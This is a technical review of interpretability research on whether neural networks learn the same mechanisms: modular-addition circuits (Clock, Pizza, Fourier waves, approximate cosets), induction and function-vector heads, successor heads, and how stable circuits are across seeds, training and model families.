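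A useful description has to make a prediction about a new model that could turn out to be false. Suppose we claim that models generally add by combining the sum's rough size with its last digit. We train a new model, find where it represents the last digits of 36 and 59, and make it treat them as 0 and 1, leaving the rough size alone. If the rough size is about 92, our description predicts 91, the nearest number that ends in 1. A model that adds column by column would no longer carry a 1, so it should answer 81. We couldn't predict either answer from the description "the model turns sums into answers."

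This reply works only if the search for the last digits isn't so flexible that it would succeed on any model. The usual safeguard is to allow only linear maps, which treat each variable as a set of directions in the model's activity. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents such a variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. A linear search could miss a mechanism in such networks.

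Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be, but their experiments suggest a practical check. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough to fit the IOI algorithm perfectly. Researchers can therefore run the same search on an untrained copy of the new model. If the search finds the mechanism there too, the match in the trained model is weak evidence that the model learned it.

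## Modular addition as a test of universality

In modular addition, the count starts again after it reaches a fixed number, called the modulus. On a 12-hour clock the modulus is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. A small network trained only on this task makes a much cleaner test of universality than a language model. With modulus 113 there are 12,769 possible sums, so researchers can check an explanation on every input. Training takes little enough compute that they can repeat it hundreds of times with different seeds and designs. They can also directly inspect the weights of a network with one layer and a few hundred neurons.

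Researchers usually hold back some of the sums from training. Many networks memorise the training sums early and get the others right only much later, a delay known as grokking. A network that correctly answers sums it wasn't trained on must have learned some general method, and the test of universality is whether separately trained networks learn the same one.

### Adding with waves

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, explained how a one-layer transformer adds with modulus 113. The network places the numbers around a circle and adds by rotating. It does this at several frequencies at once. At frequency k, each step from one number to the next is k/n of a full turn, where n is the modulus. So if w = 2πk/n, the number a sits at angle w·a. The network's embeddings hold the cosine and sine of that angle, and its attention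 heads and MLP block combine them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The output weights then give each candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

With modulus 7, 5 + 4 is 9 − 7 = 2. At frequency 1, each step round the circle is 51.4°. The cosine and sine for 5 are −0.223 and −0.975, and for 4 they are −0.901 and −0.434. The identity for the cosine of a sum gives 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223, and the identity for the sine gives 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975. The point with that cosine and sine is at 102.9°, which is two steps round the circle and so represents 2.

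These are the scores for every candidate answer at each of the three possible frequencies:

| Candidate | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
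| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

Each frequency alone gives a fairly high score to a different pair of wrong answers, so only the right answer has a high total. Combining frequencies matters more with larger moduli. With modulus 113, frequency 14 gives a score of 0.998, barely below the maximum, to an answer that is wrong by 8. Frequency 35 gives that answer −0.990, so adding the two waves almost cancels its score.

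The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Five waves of this form accounted for 95% of the variance in its logits. Removing any one of the five from the logits made the network much worse, while removing everything else reduced its loss (its error on the task) by 70%. Nanda and colleagues found that four more networks, which differed only in their random seed, used the same method with different frequencies. Each of the five networks used between three and five of the 56 available frequencies, and no frequency appeared in more than two networks.

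He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, offer an explanation for this variation. In the simpler two-layer networks they analysed, frequencies compete within each neuron during training. They prove that the winner depends on which frequency is strongest and best aligned between the neuron's random starting input and output weights.

### Different members of one family

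Modular addition is an example of a group, which is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two into a third. Another is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks use a single method for all finite groups, and that adding with waves is a special case of it.

The method relies on representations, which assign a matrix ρ(a) to each element a so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements: ρ(a)·ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The network would look up the matrices for a and b, multiply them, and score each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)·ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c. The trace is largest when c = ab. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2·cos(w(a+b−c)), twice the score in the table. Every group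 has a limited list of basic representations, which have the same role as frequencies on the clock.

Chughtai and colleagues trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups, with four seeds each, and found signs of this method in all of them. They also trained 50 MLPs on rearrangements of five objects, changing only the seed. Most learned two representations, typically the "sign" and "standard" ones, but some learned different ones or more than two. The sign representation shows only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, so by itself it narrows the 120 possible answers to 60. The standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices and is enough to identify the answer.

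Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to learn simpler representations rather than more complex ones. Networks tended to do so, but they often learned larger matrices than they needed. They also learned the standard representation more often than another of the same size that would have performed better for the same total weight. Transformers learned fewer representations than MLPs despite having more parameters. The researchers took these results as evidence for weak universality (networks learn circuits from one family) and against strong universality (networks all learn the same circuit).

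The evidence for the family depends on whether the networks multiply matrices. In the network studied most closely, 119 of the 128 neurons handled the standard representation. The product ρ(ab) accounted for only 11% of the variance in these neurons' activity, while ρ(a) and ρ(b) separately accounted for 77%. Removing the 11% destroyed the network's performance, which shows that the network relies on that part, but not that it produced it by multiplying matrices.

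*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied networks trained on the same kind of task and described a different mechanism, based on cosets. Cosets sort a group's elements into equal-sized classes. For example, rearrangements of five objects can be sorted by where they send the first object. If one rearrangement sends it to place 3, and the next sends whatever is in place 3 to place 5, then together they send it to place 5, wherever the other four objects go. That leaves 24 candidates out of 120, and other cosets can narrow them further without any matrix multiplication. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) later gave another account and tested it by using it to calculate a guaranteed minimum for a network's performance, which is harder to pass by accident than an ablation.

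### Clock and pizza

Researchers also disagreed about modular addition itself. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that some networks don't use the method Nanda and colleagues described, which they called the Clock, but another they called the Pizza. Both methods first place the two numbers on a circle. The Clock then adds their angles by multiplying cosines and sines, and attention heads can do the multiplication. The Pizza instead finds the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle, and works out the answer from that point's direction.

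Here are three sums that all equal 2 with modulus 7, at frequency 1 on a circle of radius 1:

| Sum | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 5 + 4 | 231° | 0.90 |
| 6 + 3 | 231° | 0.22 |
| 0 + 2 | 51° | 0.62 |

The directions 231° and 51° are opposite ends of one line through the centre. All sums with the same answer have midpoints on the same line, so the network has to find the line and ignore which side the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which an MLP block computes easily. The resulting score is

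| cos(w(a−b)/2) | × cos(w(a+b−c))

The first factor, the distance in the table, is the only difference from the Clock's score. It makes the Pizza's answer much more decisive for 5 + 4 than for 6 + 3, while the Clock's answers are equally decisive. When two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is the centre and gives no information. Using several frequencies helps here too, because at frequency 2 the midpoint for 6 + 3 is 0.90 from the centre.

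Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers with modulus 59. One had ordinary attention. The other had attention fixed at a constant, so that it could only add the two embeddings together. They used two measures to tell the methods apart:

- Gradient symmetricity is close to 1 if small changes to either number's embedding affect the logits in the same way, as they should when the network only adds embeddings.
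- Distance irrelevance is close to 0 if the logit of the right answer depends mainly on a − b, as it does in the Pizza, and higher if it doesn't.

The constant-attention network scored 0.99 and 0.17, and the ordinary one scored 0.33 and 0.85. The researchers also reduced the constant-attention network's embeddings to a single circle and fitted each formula to its logits. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance, and the Clock formula explained 75%.

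They then trained many transformers with attention partway between constant and ordinary. As they increased the share of ordinary attention, the networks changed sharply from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks changed at a larger share. All the networks in this comparison answered every held-out sum correctly, so accuracy could not be used to tell the two kinds apart.

The comparison left out most of the networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had embeddings that passed a strict test for circles, and 6–12% of those with two to four layers did. The others' embeddings formed lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future work. Some of these networks may also have used waves, since plotting waves of different frequencies against each other produces such curves.

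### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

By 2024, researchers had described several mechanisms for modular addition that seemed unrelated, and more for other groups. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the mechanisms for modular addition are all versions of one algorithm, and that the coset circuits for rearrangements resemble it.

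The Chinese Remainder Theorem applies to moduli that split into factors that share no divisor greater than 1, such as 91 = 7 × 13. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, there are 13 possibilities: 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Finding the number therefore reduces to two easier problems, finding its remainder for each factor. The numbers that share a remainder form a coset, and the answer is the only number in both cosets.

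A prime modulus such as 113 or 59 has no factors to split into. McCracken and colleagues therefore introduce approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for a given frequency. The earlier table for 5 + 4 shows how they work. The positive scores pick out these sets:

- Frequency 1: 1, 2 and 3
- Frequency 2: 2, 5 and 6
- Frequency 3: 0, 2 and 4

At frequency 2, the numbers are ordered 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3 around the circle, so the neighbours of 2 are 5 and 6. Only 2 is in all three sets. On this account, Clock and Pizza networks both find the answer by narrowing it down this way, though they may produce the sets by different steps.

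The account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose it uses m frequencies picked at random, each contributing a wave of height 1. With probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δ·m if

m > ( 2·ln n − 2·ln(2 − 2ρ) ) / ( ln(π/δ) − 1 )

For n = 113, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, six frequencies are enough. For a modulus ten times as large, eight are enough, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of n. When the researchers trained MLPs and both kinds of transformer on moduli of widely different sizes, the number of frequencies grew roughly as predicted.

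Their main evidence comes from MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, trained with many combinations of settings. In the first layer, nearly every neuron's input was close to one wave in a plus one wave of the same frequency in b:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

Here φ and ψ are the neuron's two phases, which shift the waves. Replacing neurons with fitted waves usually left accuracy at 100%. In deeper layers of transformers, the fit also needed waves in a+b.

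This differs from Nanda and colleagues' description, in which attention does much of the multiplying. The networks can multiply without attention. In He and colleagues' theory, neurons square their input, and the square of cos(wa) + cos(wb) contains the term 2·cos(wa)·cos(wb), which equals cos(w(a+b)) + cos(w(a−b)). The square also contains terms that don't help, but He and colleagues prove that these mostly cancel across neurons if the phases are evenly spread.

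The claim of a single algorithm is weaker than it sounds. Any wave is positive on a stretch of its circle, so a neuron whose activity fits a wave must respond to an approximate coset. The substantive findings are that waves fit so many different networks and that a few frequencies suffice. The second has an exception, since one-layer MLPs that receive the numbers without a trained embedding learn every frequency. McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding an embedding or another layer reduces this to a handful, and they don't test their conjecture that networks use approximate cosets for all groups.

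### The shape of the first layer's activity

A template can allow for both Clock and Pizza even if they don't both exist. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that Zhong and colleagues' networks differ much less than their names suggest. For each of the 3,481 sums with modulus 59, they plot the inputs to all the first-layer neurons of one frequency as one point. The points form a surface, or manifold, whose shape shows how the network has combined a and b by that layer.

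They prove that only two shapes are possible under certain conditions. Each neuron's input must be a wave in a plus a wave in b, as in McCracken and colleagues' account, and the two phases must follow the same probability distribution across training runs. If each neuron's phases are also equal, then

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = (cos wa + cos wb)·cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb)·sin φ

Every neuron then depends on the same two quantities, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. These are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, and they fill a disc. If the phases are independent, the neurons depend on four quantities, the separate cosines and sines of wa and wb, which form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Adding the coordinates for a to those for b flattens the torus into the disc. The Clock's circle can't occur in the first layer under these conditions.

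The researchers tested four designs: Zhong and colleagues' two transformers, an MLP that receives the sum of the embeddings, and one that receives them side by side. They report results for 703 one-layer networks, or 703 of each design according to an appendix. In both transformers and in the MLP that receives the sum, most neurons had nearly equal phases, which gives a disc. The MLP with side-by-side embeddings had a torus. They also examined a Pizza network and a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released, and both had a disc that captured more than 99% of the variance. In networks with two or three layers, later layers usually turned the disc or torus into a circle.

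They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally. Their appendices support a weaker conclusion. They compared the designs using a statistic that is zero for identical distributions. For the position of each neuron's strongest response, the two transformers were 0.03 apart, compared with 0.29 for the two MLPs. But for gradient symmetricity, the transformers were 0.77 apart and the MLPs 1.38, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the transformers are very close on every measure. They also note that some neurons in the ordinary-attention transformers respond to a+b directly, as the Clock requires. These networks trained on 90% of the sums, while Nanda and colleagues' trained on 30%, so a method that is rare in one set-up might be more common in the other.

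### What the networks have in common

Much of the dispute comes down to which level of description people have in mind:

| Level | Result across networks |
|---|---|
| Narrowing down the answer with waves | The same in MLPs and transformers with one to four layers |
| Shape of the first layer's activity | A disc in three designs, a torus in the fourth |
| Frequencies | Vary with the seed |
| Number of neurons involved | Varies with the training method |

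The last row comes from Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*. They trained MLPs with modulus 31 using many training methods, and every network that grokked used the same Fourier waves. With a standard method, the circuit occupied the equivalent of about 154 of the first layer's 256 neurons. When the researchers made every neuron's learning signal equally strong, the circuit occupied the equivalent of about 254. The concentrated circuits learned subtraction about twice as fast. The spread-out ones were more robust when the researchers deleted neurons at random, so two networks with the same algorithm can respond quite differently to the same ablation.

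Chughtai and colleagues' evidence against strong universality still holds for frequencies and representations. The later accounts don't dispute that these vary with the seed, but they treat the variation as a detail of one algorithm. Whether that is right depends on what someone wants to predict. The shared template is enough to predict that a new network will use waves, but not which frequencies it will use and so which ones to ablate.

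Studying more networks also changed the conclusion. Zhong and colleagues' clearest contrast was between two networks, with distance irrelevance of 0.17 and 0.85. In Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' larger sample, the values for the two transformer designs overlapped substantially, and neither of Zhong and colleagues' measures could always distinguish the designs. The larger sample only partly explains the new conclusion, because the two released networks already contained the disc and nobody had plotted their neurons in a way that would show it.

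### How much this says about large language models

The best reason to think these results carry over is that language models also represent numbers with waves, although nobody trained them specifically on modular addition. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that a Llama model uses 28 MLP neurons to add ordinary numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Patching activity from an ordinary sum into a calendar or clock question changed the answer predictably. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found waves in networks that read their input one step at a time, and *Close enough?* (2026) cites work that found similar waves across families of language models.

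But the Llama result also shows the limits of the comparison. A small network trained to add weekdays would learn waves that fit a cycle of seven. Llama adds weekdays with waves that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, because it reuses its mechanism for decimal numbers, and it presumably converts the result to a weekday separately. Researchers could have predicted from the small networks that Llama would use waves, but not which ones. Ordinary addition also requires the size of the sum, which modular addition ignores. It is still unclear whether Claude 3.5 Haiku finds last digits by rotation or from a lookup table. *Close enough?* also cites evidence that some language models use separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even when a whole three-digit number is one token.

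Small networks may also make universality look weaker than it is, because they may vary more in the frequencies they learn than language models do. With a prime modulus, renumbering the clock turns any frequency into any other, so nothing about the task favours frequency 14 over frequency 35, and the random starting weights determine which frequencies a network learns. Decimal numbers aren't symmetrical in this way, and periods of 2, 5 and 10 fit them especially well. This could be why language models with different designs learn similar periods. McCracken and colleagues saw a related effect with modulus 66, where networks tended to learn frequencies that match its factors.

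Two models that use the same frequencies may still differ in the rest of their mechanism. *Convergent Evolution* reports that models can learn similar representations of numbers and still differ fundamentally in the structure they build on them. The Clock and Pizza networks had the same circles in their embeddings, and researchers had to train hundreds of copies and check each one on every possible sum to show how much the networks shared after the embeddings. Researchers can't retrain a large language model hundreds of times or test it on every sentence, so when they find the same waves in two of them, they have far less evidence about whether the rest of the mechanism matches.

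## Recurring heads and circuits in language models

Researchers mostly look for recurring mechanisms in existing language models, or in models small enough to train many times. The best-supported example is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated text.

### How an induction head works

Suppose a text contains the tokens "green kettle seven green". If the pattern repeats, "kettle" comes next. Two heads in different layers produce this prediction:

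1. At "kettle", a previous-token head reads the position before it and records in the residual stream that the previous token was "green".
2. At the second "green", an induction head in a later layer looks for a position where the previous token was "green". It finds "kettle", attends to it and raises its logit.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, even one that never occurred in training. An ordinary one-layer model can't implement it, because step 2 relies on information from an earlier layer.

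Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define induction heads by their behaviour, since weights are much harder to analyse in large models. They give the model a sequence of random tokens, which it can't have learned in training, and then repeat the sequence. During the repeat, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time, and raises that token's logit.

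Researchers can apply this definition to any transformer without matching head numbers across models. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) applied the attention half of the test to Llama-3-8B. About 3% of the heads, or roughly 30 of 1,024, gave at least 0.3 of their attention to the correct token on average, and some gave as much as 0.98.

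### Thirty-four models during training

Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers at many stages of training. They wanted to know whether induction heads cause in-context learning, which they defined as better prediction later in a text:

in-context learning = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500

The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many texts. In models with more than one layer, the difference in loss between positions 50 and 500 rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models formed no induction heads and gained little in-context learning.

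The timing fits the two-step mechanism. The previous-token heads that Trott followed in Pythia models emerged between about 1.1 and 4.2 billion tokens, slightly before this window. But timing alone doesn't establish a cause, because models might gain a general ability to combine layers at this point, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible at the same time.

Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that, when a head decides where to attend, the key for each position also includes some of the key from the position before:

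new key(j) = s × key(j) + (1 − s) × key(j − 1)

Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns for each head. The mixing performs step 1, so induction needs only one layer. One-layer models with this change acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than they did without the change.

The researchers also removed heads one by one and found that in small models without MLP blocks, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. They did not run this test on their largest models and described the evidence there as correlational. The evidence is therefore strong that induction heads form in transformers of many sizes, but only suggestive that they account for most in-context learning in large ones.

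Similar circuits may form even without attention heads. *Towards Universality* (2024) reports that Mamba, which keeps a running state instead of using attention, has induction circuits with a structure analogous to those in transformers, though with an "off-by-one" difference in position.

### The dispute over in-context learning

"In-context learning" also often refers to few-shot learning, where a prompt gives several examples of a task, such as countries paired with their capitals, and the model has to complete a new one. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested whether induction heads explain this ability too in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*

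The rival explanation involves function vector (FV) heads, whose output encodes which task the examples demonstrate. To find them, the researchers shuffle the answers in a prompt, so that the examples no longer show the task. They then replace one head's output with its average output on intact prompts:

FV score = probability of the right answer with the replacement − probability without it

If the replacement raises "Paris" from 5% to 25% after "France", the head scores 0.20 on that prompt.

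Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of attention heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector (FV) score in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven models, no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But FV heads still typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing many induction heads therefore also removes some FV heads, which encode the task. This could explain why earlier studies found that removing induction heads damaged few-shot learning.

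To separate the two effects, they removed induction heads while protecting the top FV heads, and then did the reverse. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing FV heads still reduced accuracy substantially. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more than FV heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew.

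Much of the dispute therefore comes from using one name for two abilities. The comparison also favours FV heads somewhat, because the researchers chose them for their effect on few-shot tasks but chose induction heads for their attention on random tokens. They reduced this advantage by scoring FV heads on 26 tasks and testing on 19 others, but the test tasks were still few-shot.

In seven Pythia models, induction heads emerged at around training step 1,000 of 143,000 and FV heads at around step 16,000. Many FV heads had high induction scores early in training, but no induction head started out as an FV head. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that learning induction helps models learn the more complex FV mechanism.

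The most important result for universality is that the same type of head can exist in every model but matter more in some than in others. In the smallest model, removing either type of head had a similar effect on few-shot accuracy. Someone who generalised from that model would correctly expect to find induction heads in a larger one, but would misjudge how much few-shot learning depends on them.

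### Successor heads

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, describe another recurring type of head, the successor head. Given "Monday", it raises the logit of "Tuesday", and it does the same for months and numbers. They found such heads in language models of different sizes and designs. They also found shared "mod 10" features, which group numbers by last digit, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku's "ends in 6" features do.

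*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tests for these heads with a method adapted from Gould and colleagues. The test uses the weights to calculate what a head would output if it attended only to one word, such as "Tuesday". The head passes for that word if its output raises the logit of "Wednesday" more than that of any other word on a list of days, months and numbers. The head's score is the share of words for which it passes.

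The test for successor heads measures a head's output, while attention tests for induction heads measure which tokens a head attends to. Neither test alone shows that a head serves the same purpose in two models. Gould and colleagues also found that successor heads have other functions, so a high score on the successor test doesn't fully describe what a head does.

### A stable algorithm with changing heads

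Tigges and colleagues followed whole circuits through training. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens, and four tasks:

- indirect object identification (IOI)
- subject-verb agreement
- choosing a later year
- choosing "he" or "she" to match a name

At each saved checkpoint, they used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

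The heads in these circuits changed even when performance stayed the same. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 (head 6 of layer 4) began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens, then suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Near the end of training, the main successor head, 5.9, lost that role just as head 11.0 took it on.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, they studied three links in the IOI circuit:

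| Link | Heads that should supply it |
|---|---|
| Into the logits | Name movers and copy-suppression heads |
| Into the name movers | S-inhibition heads |
| Into the S-inhibition heads | Induction and duplicate-token heads |

They reclassified the heads at each checkpoint using the same criteria, then used path patching to calculate

share = effect of the expected types of head / effect of all heads that feed the link

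Suppose the effects of all heads on the logits add up to 2.0, and one name mover supplies 1.5 of that, a share of 75%. The share stays the same if that head loses its role and another name mover supplies the 1.5 instead, but it falls if heads of an unknown type take over.

The shares stayed fairly level throughout training in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the link into the logits. This is good evidence that the roles persist even as the individual heads filling them change.

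This result is weaker evidence that the researchers know the complete algorithm. If the heads in the explanation account for 50% of a link's effect, heads outside it account for the other half. The test for the last link is also lenient, because a head counts if its induction or duplicate-token score is above average. Tigges and colleagues tested the algorithm's stability only for IOI.

Pythia-160M used no duplicate-token heads, but the larger models did. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the logits of words that have already appeared, help Pythia by suppressing the wrong name, whereas in GPT-2 small they suppress the right one. Circuit size correlated with model size (0.6 to 0.9), partly because more heads shared each role in larger models. All the models studied belong to one family and learned from the same text, so the study can't establish whether the roles recur more widely.

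### Retraining the same design

Pythia's training runs show how heads change within a model. Bali and colleagues retrained 26 small transformer designs with up to 50 seeds, showing how much heads vary between models.

A head's attention pattern on a prompt is a table of how much each token attends to itself and to each earlier token. The researchers compared two heads by the cosine similarity of these tables, averaged over 100 prompts. For head h in one copy, they then calculated

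stability(h) = average over the other copies of ( highest similarity between h and any head in the same layer )

If the best matches in three other copies have similarities of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.75, the head's stability is 0.75.

Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In models with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was usually 40–80% of the way through, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores only slightly. Heads in the middle layers often had their best match in a neighbouring layer, so some heads may form a little earlier or later in another copy of the model.

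Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. This may be why training with AdamW, which keeps weights small through a form of weight decay, made heads recur more reliably in the deeper models.

Bali and colleagues also removed each head and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. In deeper layers, removing less stable heads tended to hurt prediction more. If this holds generally, the heads that most need explaining would be the hardest to find again in another model. But the evidence is thin, since the correlations within each layer were small and noisy. The researchers' summary for the machine learning conference ICML limits the claim to "some deeper layers".

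Some of the similarity between heads is automatic. The first token can attend only to itself, so every head has the same first row in its table. Two heads that attend to entirely different tokens in every later row would still have a similarity of 0.20 on a five-token prompt, but only 0.02 on a 50-token prompt. This effect may explain part of the sharp fall in stability that the researchers found as prompts grew from five to 50 tokens.

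Even a perfect match in attention would not prove that two heads have the same function. Heads with opposite effects could match, such as the name movers and negative name movers in GPT-2 small. Comparing attention could also miss a shared function if two models spread it over different heads. Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it, which fits this possibility. However, they measured similarity differently for the residual stream, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

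### The same tasks in different model families

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested both attention patterns and causal effects in three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different text. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only eight of 64 MLP blocks.

Xu gave all three models the same prompts and chose heads by the same attention criteria. For example, a head fits the name-mover pattern if, at the end of an IOI sentence, it attends more to the right name than to the repeated one. Xu then replaced the chosen heads' outputs with averages. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, where accuracy means that the right answer is the model's top prediction:

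| Task and heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI: previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| IOI: heads with the name-mover pattern | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| IOI: heads with the S-inhibition pattern | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Later year: five heads that best fit the task | −69 | −1 | −5 |

Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE all had heads with the expected attention patterns, but the importance of these heads varied greatly. The heads that seemed to suit the year task, which requires comparing numbers, were crucial in Pythia and nearly irrelevant in OLMo. In OLMoE, removing previous-token heads did the most damage on the year task and two others, continuing ordered sequences and remembering who lives in which city. Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models may generally build on previous-token heads, but tested only one such model.

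The IOI result for Pythia seems to contradict Tigges and colleagues, who found that name movers and copy-suppression heads supply most of the direct effect on the logits in that family. Both findings could be right if backup heads take over for removed name movers, as they do in GPT-2 small. Pythia 1B shows signs of redundancy. Removing the name-mover and S-inhibition patterns together lowered accuracy by 53 points, much more than removing either alone, and made the model favour the wrong name on average.

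The choice of measure also affects the comparison. In OLMoE, removing the S-inhibition heads hardly changed accuracy but reduced the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, so these heads do affect how much higher the model scores the right name than the wrong one. Accuracy also counts any answer that isn't a name as wrong. OLMoE gave such answers on about 41% of prompts, which may explain how removing heads could raise its accuracy by 26 points.

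Xu reports that GPT-2 small preferred the right name on 57% of IOI prompts, while Wang and colleagues found that it did so on more than 99% of similar sentences. GPT-2 isn't in the main comparison, but the discrepancy is a reason for caution about Xu's set-up and is large enough that someone should repeat the experiment.

*Beyond Patching* (2026) found more agreement between the models at a coarser level. It grouped 12 tasks by how similar their circuits were, separately for GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The groups were the same except that in Pythia-160M, the task of linking people to professions was no longer grouped with the tasks about gender. But the heads that many tasks shared didn't carry over. GPT-2 small had many such heads in its first three layers, and causal tests confirmed their importance. The nine candidates in Pythia-160M helped noticeably only on two tasks about gender, where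 a random set of components did at least as well.

### One head or five

The three models in Xu's study come from different families, but each comes from a single training run. Some of the differences between them might therefore have appeared between two runs of the same model. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen.

One study patched in the activations of sets of heads from a second prompt with a different answer, and counted a success when the model switched to that answer. It then looked for the smallest set that succeeded on more than 90% of prompt pairs.

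Among ten runs of Pythia-160M that differed only in their seed, one needed a single head and another needed five, though their accuracy on the task was almost the same (99% and 97%). Two larger chat models both recalled facts with perfect accuracy, but one needed two heads and the other three.

However, the number of heads can exaggerate the difference between two models. Suppose the best single head in one model succeeds on 91% of pairs, while the best sets of one to five heads in another succeed on 89.0%, 89.4%, 89.7%, 89.9% and 90.1%. If the threshold is 90%, the first model needs one head and the second needs five, although their best single heads are only two points apart. He and colleagues call such jumps "cliffs". In a small recurrent network, they saw the number drop from four to three between two training checkpoints with no loss of accuracy.

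A different number of heads also doesn't imply a different algorithm. A function performed by one head in one run may be split among five in another, as Tigges and colleagues saw in larger Pythia models. To tell whether the algorithm is the same, researchers would have to test what each of the five heads reads and writes.

### Evidence for a claim about many models

A claim that a circuit recurs is convincing only if researchers fix the criterion for a match before they examine the new models. Otherwise, they can keep adjusting it until they find a match. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), which studies how models manage, write and read an AI agent's stored memory, uses a fixed procedure. It starts with Qwen-3 models, then applies the same prompts, tracing rule and limit of ten features to two Gemma-3 models. It identifies the features separately in each model using 70% of the prompts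 and keeps the rest for testing.

In both families, features for managing memory became detectable in smaller models than features for writing or reading it. This order is a prediction that could have failed in Gemma. But it concerns only the model size at which mechanisms become detectable, and a claim that the two families use the same steps would need a separate criterion.

Supporting the claim also requires several independently trained models from each family. With only one Pythia model and one OLMo model, a difference between them could come from the family or from the random seed. If five runs of each model gave similar results within a family and different results between families, the difference would much more likely come from the design or the training data.

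Each of these models needs its own causal test, because finding the expected attention pattern doesn't show that a head has the expected effect. Pythia 1B has heads with the name-mover pattern, but its accuracy rose when Xu removed them.

Finally, researchers need to know what they would find by chance. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) tests induction heads against a common baseline, which is to remove the same number of random heads from each layer. A single random draw can be misleading. In Xu's first test on OLMo, removing random heads improved IOI accuracy by 5 points, so Xu described the advantage of the S-inhibition heads as infinite. Over ten draws, random removal lowered accuracy by 6.6 points on average, and the advantage fell to a factor of 4.8.

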